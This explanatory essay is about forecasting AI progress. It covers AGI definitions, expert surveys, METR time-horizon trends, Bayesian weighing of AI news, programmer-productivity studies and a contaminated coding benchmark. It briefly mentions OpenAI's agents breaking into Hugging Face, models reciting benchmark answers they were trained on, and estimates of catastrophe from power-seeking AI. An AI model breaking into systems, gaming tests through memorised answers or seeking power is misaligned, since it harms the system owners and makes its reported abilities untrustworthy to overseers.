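Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Sarma and colleagues describe eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", which leaves open which work counts and how much is "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead define AGI using tests of ten mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on these tests and GPT-5 scored 57%. A system could score 100% and still be too expensive to employ.

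In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on LEAP, its long-running panel, when AI would meet a demanding standard. A commercially available system would have to outperform a professional who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median in early 2026 was about 2033, but Sarma and colleagues point out that its criteria set a lower bar than many definitions. One person could therefore hold both dates without contradiction.

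People may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

The LEAP date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. They then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen, with medians of 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5%. Reporting only that experts expect AGI by 2050 omits the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this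 century.

### A question that its own authors misreported

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the institute reported this as the chance that the average expert gave the scenario itself.

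A share is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think she has a 90% chance of winning. Suppose a panellist, Carla, thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. So the same view about AI could lead her to answer 20, 26 or 10, depending on how she read the question. The scoring rule favoured the average, 26, which few people would work out in the middle of a long survey. At least one panellist later admitted misreading the question.

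Outside readers spotted the problem, and in December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The readers had also noticed that the panel couldn't answer "none of these". Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Anyone who expected less than that still had to pick "slow", so the panellists were only judging which scenario would fit best.

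The institute had a good reason for its design, because no official statistic in 2030 will show whether progress was "rapid", whereas the panel's verdict will be on record and forecasts of it can be scored. It would have been better to ask panellists how likely they think rapid progress is, to get their own view, and separately what the panel will later say, to check their accuracy.

### Starting from what has happened before

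Once the question is fixed, a good way to get a first estimate is to find the base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. The couple would probably learn more by asking about their builder's last ten kitchens than by asking him for a detailed schedule, because his record includes unforeseen problems such as burst pipes and missing tiles. If seven of the ten were late, 70% is a sensible starting credence that theirs will be late too. They can then adjust for something particular to their kitchen, such as the cabinets having already arrived.

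With AI, it is harder to decide which past cases are similar. One example is estimating when AI will raise productivity across the economy. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where the gains from electricity came two to four decades after firms began adopting it. If AI follows the same pattern, counting from ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, the gains would come between 2042 and 2062. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, because software doesn't need new wiring. This is a reason to expect a shorter delay, though the productivity gains will probably take longer than the growth in users did, since opening an account is much easier than reorganising a company.

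Sarma and colleagues suggest, from limited data, that people tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. LEAP's median of 24 years falls within that range. It could still be right, but the match is a reason to look for evidence that the date rests on more than habit.

### Extending a trend

For something that changes as fast as AI, the rate of change is often a better guide than past frequencies. Trend extrapolation means continuing a measured trend at its past rate. It takes little effort, and on AI benchmarks it has often matched or beaten forecasters' own judgement. For a quantity that keeps doubling:

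future value = present value × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and 8.4 months of the year remained. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will double 1.2 times by the end of December and reach about 3.4 hours (1.5 × 2^1.2). If it doubles every four months, it will double 2.1 times and reach about 6.4 hours.

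Both doubling times come from METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. The January 2026 revision gives more exact figures, which depend on where the trend starts. These figures are for 50% success, but METR says the trend at 80% is very similar.

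| Trend measured from | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 11 hours |

The panel's median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, close to what the seven-month trend predicts. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The record jumps when a strong model comes out, so a smooth trend that is accurate over a year can be far off over three weeks.

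A forecaster can also check one answer against another. The same experts gave even odds of an 8-hour horizon by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about 1.2 doublings. If the horizon took from the end of 2026 until some time in 2030 to grow that much, each doubling would take at least 29 months, four times as long as on the slowest trend METR has measured. Some experts may have had reasons to expect such a slowdown, but others probably answered the two questions without comparing them.

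METR published its latest measurement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the one-week figure is for 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually are, it can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecasts for 80%. In early 2026 the longest time horizon at 50% was about eight times the longest at 80%. If that ratio still held, a 40-hour week would correspond to an 80% horizon of about five hours, which matches what doubling every four months would have produced by November. This is only a rough check, because METR has changed its tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains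 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

### Adjusting the trend

A reason to depart from a trend has to be something the trend doesn't already include. The billions that companies are spending on AI don't qualify, because companies were also spending more each year while METR was measuring the trend.

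One possible reason to raise the estimate is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress on one index of Anthropic's benchmark scores has nearly doubled in speed. METR thinks AI probably caused much of this, but has no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning. A forecaster might shorten the doubling time somewhat, but halving it would assume that one company's results apply to the whole field.

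There is also an argument for a lower estimate. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent pace, about tenfold a year, partly to a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once this training uses a large share of the available computing power, that share can't keep rising quickly, so the essay predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The mechanism makes sense, but tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate as in November's reports, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

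A tenfold increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. As a result, time horizons may appear to grow faster within the 2-to-30-minute range than they do afterwards.

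The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so a forecast with the right growth rate could still be wrong about the date of a milestone by about five months on the fast trend, or eight on the slow one.

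### Two errors in Todd's forecasts

When an old trend and a new one disagree, splitting the difference limits the size of the worst miss but gives a forecast that matches neither trend. Todd did this in many of his early forecasts. In the METR example, the midpoint between 3.4 and 6.4 hours is 4.9. The midpoint gets further from both trends over time. Two years after the same starting point, the slow trend gives 16 hours, the fast one 96 and the midpoint 56.

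It is better to give each trend a probability. Someone who thinks the two trends are equally likely can say "50% near 3.4 hours, 50% near 6.4", and shift probability from one to the other as measurements come in. They should also leave some probability for results that fit neither trend. Todd says he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further. His forecast for the 80% horizon did better, at 6 hours with a range of about 5 to 9.

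Todd also erred by assuming that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score passed that a year early. He forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were still higher than most people's.

A score can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so it often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. Odds make this easier to see. A score of 2% means one success for every 49 failures, and 4% means about two for every 49, so the odds have doubled. If each equal step of progress doubles the odds again, the scores soon leave the straight line:

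| Steps of progress | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds double at each step | 2% | 4% | 14% | 40% | 72% | 91% |
| Two points added at each step | 2% | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 20% |

After one step, nobody could tell the two rows apart. The S-curve is also an assumption. It can fail if some questions are faulty or far harder than the rest, because scores may then stall well below 100%.

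### Giving a range

Giving a range along with a single estimate lets people judge how surprised to be if the estimate turns out wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40, leaving 60% for the range in between. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent progress might be faster.

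By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already thought this forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated the horizon of a new Anthropic model at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the working week reported in November is a 50% horizon, it falls at the very top of her range with more than a month left in the forecast period. A well-calibrated forecaster can get one result like that, but if their results keep landing at the top of their ranges, their medians are too low.

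It is important to say whether a forecast date is a median or a most likely value. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 18% in 2028, 14% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the other 48% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2028, but the milestone has only a 28% chance of arriving by the end of that year. The median is 2030. For AI milestones, the median is usually later than the most likely year, because a milestone can be delayed by decades but can't arrive before today.

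*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, is the best-known case. According to Todd, it used the dates its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Anyone who took the title to mean "probably by 2027" would have misunderstood it, whether they were alarmed by the scenario or mocked it.

A detailed scenario also comes true only if every step in it happens. Its probability is the product of each step's chance, given that the earlier steps have happened. If there are ten steps and each has a 90% chance, the whole scenario has about a 35% chance. People often forget this when a story is vivid, because the details that make it less likely also make it easier to imagine.

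Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the other direction. In August 2015, Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was unreasonable, but the method had a visible weakness. Whatever carried Trump through the early stages, such as loyal supporters and constant press coverage, would also help in the later ones. Silver should have estimated the chance at each stage for a candidate who had survived the earlier ones.

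In 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He assigned them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Lowering every figure by ten points gives 1.6%, and raising them all by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives 13%. So errors too small to notice at each step can change the answer eightfold. A list of steps may also omit other routes to the same result.

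One way to test such an argument is to write the opposite one in the same form. For example, if avoiding a catastrophe requires six things to go right, each with an 80% chance, the chance of avoiding it is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. If both lists seem reasonable, the answer depends more on how someone divided up the problem than on the evidence. It also helps to estimate the overall probability directly, for example from a base rate, and find out why the results differ.

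### What a single probability hides

Some people object to giving any single probability for an AI catastrophe. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, illustrates the objection with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, and one has a star while two are blank. You could reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, the proportion among the sides you have seen. But anywhere from one to four of the six sides could have a star, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 2/3.

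Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence for a star, and the 4/6 Plausibility, meaning what remains after removing the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. The same approach gives an expert's view of a catastrophe three parts that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance. The probability is then

probability = C ÷ (C + N)

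An expert who assigns 0.25 for a risk, 0.75 against it and nothing to ignorance gives it a probability of 25%. So does an expert who assigns 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 to ignorance. A policymaker who hears only "25%" can't tell whether the expert claims to understand the risk well, like the first, or admits to knowing almost nothing about it, like the second.

Survey evidence supports the worry that some stated probabilities don't reflect settled beliefs. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered as a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, when they filled in "1 in X" alongside examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. People with a settled belief about the risk would not give such different answers.

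Replacing the number creates a problem because people still have to act. If a game costs $1.50 and pays $6 when the die shows a star, it is worth playing when the chance of a star is above 25%. A player going by Belief, which is 17%, would refuse, while one going by Plausibility, which is 67%, would play. Anyone who decides has treated the chance as above or below 25%, even if they won't name a number.

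Some philosophers defend imprecise probabilities, the view that when evidence is thin, a person's credence should be a range, such as 10% to 80%. Adam Elga argued against this in 2010 with two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is sure to gain $5. But for someone whose range is 10% to 80%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of the range, so a natural rule for using ranges allows them to refuse first one and then the other. Defenders reply that a sensible person would consider the bets together. That solves Elga's case, but most real decisions arrive one at a time, and nobody knows which later decisions they should be considered with.

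There is also more than one way to combine ranges from different experts. Lohn gives the example of two experts who put a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If both assign the remaining percentage to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to evidence against a catastrophe, their combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules one uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of method is a serious weakness, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

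The extra answers show how much a credence might change, and so whether it is worth finding out more before deciding. Lohn's die and a die known to have exactly two stars both give a 1/3 chance, which makes the $1.50 game worth playing. Suppose the price rises to $1.80, so that the chance has to be above 30%, and someone offers to show you another side first. This would tell you nothing new about the die with two stars. With Lohn's die, a star would raise your estimate to 2/4, but a blank would lower it to 1/4 and you would not play.

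## Judging how much a piece of news should count

AI news is selected by the people who release it, whereas whoever shows you another side of Lohn's die doesn't pick the side to suit themselves. Companies decide which test results to announce, and editors decide which studies will interest their readers. Anyone judging how far a report should change their mind has to allow for those choices.

The likelihood ratio still determines how much a report should count, but people often consider only how probable the report would be if their view were true. Someone who thinks AI is overrated reads about a lawyer who filed a brief full of court cases that a chatbot had invented, and feels confirmed because they would expect such a story. But so many people use AI that a few would make this mistake even if the systems were right 99.9% of the time. The story is nearly as likely if the view is false,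 so the ratio is close to 1 and the view should hardly change.

Three questions help estimate both parts of the ratio. Who chose to publish the report, and would they have published the opposite result? Which AI systems does it cover, and how old are those systems? How much of it did the reader already know?

### One update and three repeats

Suppose that a reader called Nadia gives 30% to the claim that Anthropic's models are improving at least one and a half times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. On 5 November 2026 she reads METR's estimate that they are improving about twice as fast. Benchmark scores are noisy, so she thinks METR would be 60% likely to publish such an estimate if the claim were true and 20% likely if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20, or 3. Her 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so

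odds after = 3/7 × 3 = 9/7

and her credence rises to 9/16, or 56%.

The same day she sees an AP (2026) story that also says Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. AP was reporting METR's analysis, and would have done so whether METR was right or wrong. Since she has already read METR's estimate, the story is about equally likely either way, and she should stay at 56%. If she multiplied her odds by 3 again, she would reach 79%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) discussed the same assessment within a week. If she counted these two, the AP story and METR's estimate as separate evidence, she would end up at 97%.

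A later article does help if it contains details the reader had missed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central figure as 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. If Nadia hadn't known this, she should lower her original ratio, perhaps from 3 to 2, which would put her at 46%. She shouldn't count the article as a second report, because its details only change how much weight to give METR's.

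What she believed beforehand also matters. Mowshowitz writes that METR's assessment moved many people towards shorter timelines, but also that it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying. Readers who already trusted the companies' claims had little reason to change their timelines. Those who suspected the companies of boasting had more reason to, because METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews there and took no payment. But METR's evidence isn't fully independent, since the internal data came from Anthropic.

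### Evidence that somebody selected

A restaurant displays a glowing review in its window. Suppose 60% of diners would write a glowing review of a good restaurant, and 10% would write one of a mediocre restaurant. If the owner had picked the review at random, it would have a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of the restaurant being good. But the owner picked the best of twenty. A good restaurant is almost certain to get at least one glowing review in twenty, and a mediocre one has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the ratio is only about 1.1, even though the review is genuine.

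If a company tests a model on twenty benchmarks and announces only the best three, those three overstate how well the model did overall. The company's results count for more if it promised in advance to publish whatever it found, or if it publishes something it would rather not have found.

METR's assessment is harder to judge because Anthropic removed evidence from it, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. So the public got METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them.

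Readers who can't see the evidence can only assign a likelihood ratio to METR's verdict on it. Like patients who accept a diagnosis without studying the scan, they rely on the expert's skill and honesty and give up the chance to spot a mistake. That chance matters here because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's guess that AI itself causes about 80% of the speed-up is especially hard to check from outside, since it depends on how Anthropic's researchers work. The verdict should therefore count for less than it would if readers could see the evidence.

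Readers can infer little from Anthropic's redactions about what it hid, including whether it is alarming. A company that wanted to protect its methods would certainly remove descriptions of techniques that work, but it would also remove accounts of failed experiments, because those accounts would save its rivals time. The redactions are therefore likely whether the hidden work succeeded or failed.

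An earlier report shows how much wording can leave out. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had greatly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a speed-up above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic would have been about as likely to write the public sentence if its best estimate had been 1.5, so the sentence gave readers almost no help in telling 1.5 from 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

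### Does AI make programmers faster?

Within about a year, researchers reported three findings that can all be true: AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, programmers at one company doubled their output, and AI raised coding activity by 180% but the amount of finished software by only 30%.

The slowdown comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers were recruited to do 246 real tasks on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed each task before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it, so they couldn't save AI for the tasks that suited it. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor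 with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting cuts of 39% and 38%. This greatly weakens testimonials as evidence. If programmers report a 20% gain even when AI is slowing them down, such a report is likely whether or not AI helps. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks tracked the actual times fairly well, so their error was about the effect of AI rather than about judging time in general. METR (2026) later criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

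Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects well, so they needed less help. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or better models.

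In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports results for ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warned about posts claiming that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, and METR called the data unreliable.

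The second trial shows how a correct calculation can mislead. Assuming the measurement errors follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the new developers' result is about 50 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it cut their time by 20%. That ratio would be strong evidence against a large speed-up if the developers had submitted a fair sample of their tasks, but 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If the tasks that AI helps with most are missing, METR could easily measure a saving of 4% when the true saving is 20%, so the ratio is little evidence against a large speed-up. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early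 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured output instead of time. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually check before accepting. In records of 802 developers, monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, from 21.2 to 44.3.

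AI may not have caused the whole increase. In their preferred estimate, the researchers compare each developer with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute a 46% rise to AI at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though these probably understate a gain that grows with use. The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting the target simply by splitting changes into smaller ones. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than an average.

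In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used everything from autocomplete to independent agents made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes. They worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, which are packaged versions of a program. Demirer and colleagues suggest that people still have to review and launch what AI writes, which slows the whole process. They also found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they checked, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them.

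Two articles about this study give very different impressions. MIT Sloan reported a substantial boost in writing code and a weaker one in shipping it. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) said AI was only making developers busier, and cited 741% more code against 20% more releases. Those figures are accurate for agents that work alongside a developer, but 20% more releases is still a gain. A reader who counted one article for AI and one against would mistake one study for two that disagree.

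| Study | Data from | Developers | Measure | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | February to June 2025 | 16 experts on mature projects | Time per task | 19% more |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | 10 of the same experts, 47 others | Time per task | 18% less and 4% less, both uncertain |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | 802 at one company | Pull requests | 46% more (preferred estimate) |
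| Demirer and colleagues | 2022 to 2026 | Over 100,000 on GitHub | Commits, releases | 180% more, 30% more |

The first trial, which found the slowdown, used the oldest tools. If METR's time horizon has doubled every four months since April 2025, the best models of December 2026 can complete tasks about 32 times as long as the models in that trial could. They won't be 32 times as helpful, but the trial is now weak evidence about what programmers gain from AI. Even the data from He and colleagues stop in April 2026, about two doublings ago.

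The kind of project also matters. The projects in METR's first trial averaged ten years old and more than a million lines of code. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from zero. The two studies' results for old code are therefore much closer than their headline results.

Finally, the studies measure different things. Taking 18% less time per task means doing 22% more tasks per hour, but only if people fill the saved time with similar work. They may instead fill it with tasks that weren't worth doing before. In a May survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much AI increased people's speed and how much it increased the value of their work.

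The size of the gain is still unclear because the later studies either lack random assignment or have severe selection bias. Someone who in mid-2025 saw a 50% chance that AI sped up experts on familiar code had good reason to go well below 50% after the first trial, and has good reason to be well above 50% now. The evidence that AI has greatly increased the amount of useful software is much weaker.

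### A benchmark that wore out

For a year and a half, AI developers used SWE-bench Verified as a standard test of programming. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, a model is given the code and a description of a bug, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests it can't see. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

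OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models often failed. Engineers found faults in 82 of them (59.4%) that made success extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the problems or answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one of the original repairs exactly.

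Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them. If 82 of the 500 problems are nearly impossible, a model that solved all the others without having seen the answers would score about 84%. Scores would have slowed near that ceiling even if the models were improving as fast as ever, so the best score's small rise over six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, doesn't show that AI was levelling off at programming. A later rise to 90% would be just as hard to interpret, since it could mean that models had memorised more answers.

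The 59.4% also applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, all of which a model had struggled with. The 82 problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, still well above the error rate of 5% to 10% that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives as its earlier estimate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In February it improved the software through which models work on the problems and raised the limits on how much text they could process, and scores rose significantly. A difference between a January score and a March score might therefore come from the test conditions instead of the models.

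OpenAI published examples of its own model reciting the benchmark's answers. Others can check those examples, so the case for retiring the benchmark doesn't depend on trusting the company. That matters because a developer might be glad to drop a test on which its progress has slowed, although OpenAI was also admitting flaws in a benchmark it had built.

### A discovery that another team recognised

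In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Hunt (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

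The objection makes the system more likely to be real, since two groups found it, but greatly weakens the claim that the discovery was new. Mestre also thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, which outsiders can't judge without detailed records of the agents' work.

Some readers will suspect that the Copenhagen work leaked into Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Anthropic's answer that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them. A leak would make a match almost certain, but a match would be fairly likely even without one, because people who search the same databases often find the same things. If that chance is one in three, a match is about three times as likely with a leak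 as without one, which raises a suspicion of 5% to 14%. Even 14% is probably too high, because many laboratories discuss unpublished work with Claude, and the public hears only from one that recognises its own results. The chance that this happens to some laboratory is higher than the chance that it happens to any particular one.

Who found the system first matters little for judging what AI can do. If Claude worked without much guidance, it matched the unpublished work of specialists. The system's function matters more, but nobody knew it in early October.

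### When nothing happens

The same rule applies when the evidence is that something hasn't happened. Scott Alexander's essay *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the example of the war in Ukraine, where some people warned that giving Ukraine more powerful weapons might provoke Russia to use a nuclear one. Suppose that on one theory each new type of weapon carries a 2% chance of this, and on the other it carries none. Someone starts with even odds, and then three new types arrive without a nuclear attack. The chance of that was 0.98³, or 94.1%, on the first theory and 100% on the second. The odds on the first theory therefore move from 1:1 to 0.941:1, which lowers its probability from 50% to 48.5%.

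To a casual observer the warning has failed three times, but the probability that it is right has fallen by only 1.5 percentage points. It would take about 34 steps without harm to halve the odds. Alexander compares the people giving such warnings to a doctor who advises a patient against taking 100 mg of an untested drug, then 250 mg, then 500 mg. The patient takes each dose, feels fine and decides that the doctor is a fraud, then takes 1,000 mg and dies.

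Unlike the 2% calculation, the drug example includes a danger that grows with the dose. Suppose that on one theory the drug is harmless, and on the other the first four doses carry risks of death of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. If the two theories start out equally likely, the patient's survival of three doses lowers the probability of the dangerous one only to 47%. But the patient's chance of dying from the next dose is now about 24%, compared with 0.05% for the first.

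Alexander makes the same argument about people who worry each time developers train a much larger model. A harmless model is weak evidence against them if they meant that it had a small chance of being dangerous, but strong evidence if they said that disaster was almost certain. A theory that gave each new model a 90% chance of causing disaster would fall from 50% likely to about 0.1% after three harmless models. A warning without a number can't lose credibility in this way, which is a good reason to ask for a number.

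The argument also depends on having a reason to expect the danger to grow. Alexander contrasts warnings about AI with those of someone who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy. Nothing makes that outcome more likely with each election, so a reader should keep the same low estimate and trust the person less. AI is different because more capable systems can do more damage. Alexander thought it would be surprising if AI never learned to hack important systems, and OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face.

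Reassuring news should be judged the same way. METR and Anthropic judged that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, and none has followed in the more than four months since. Four months without a catastrophe would have a 99.6% chance if the risk were 0.1% a month, and a 96% chance if it were 1% a month. The ratio of those chances is only 1.04, so the quiet months add almost no support for the assessment, which has to rest on the evidence behind it.

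Enthusiasts can make the patient's mistake too, by laughing at everyone who has predicted that AI progress will slow. No trend can keep doubling forever, so those predictions resemble the doctor's warnings. The essay on METR's time horizons predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Suppose its author gave this an 80% chance, spread evenly over the two years. If that forecast was right, there was still a 63% chance of seeing no slowdown by the end of November 2026. Someone who began with even odds between the forecast and a theory of no slowdown at all, and had seen none by then, would lower the forecast's probability from 50% to 39%, which weakens it but is far from refuting it.

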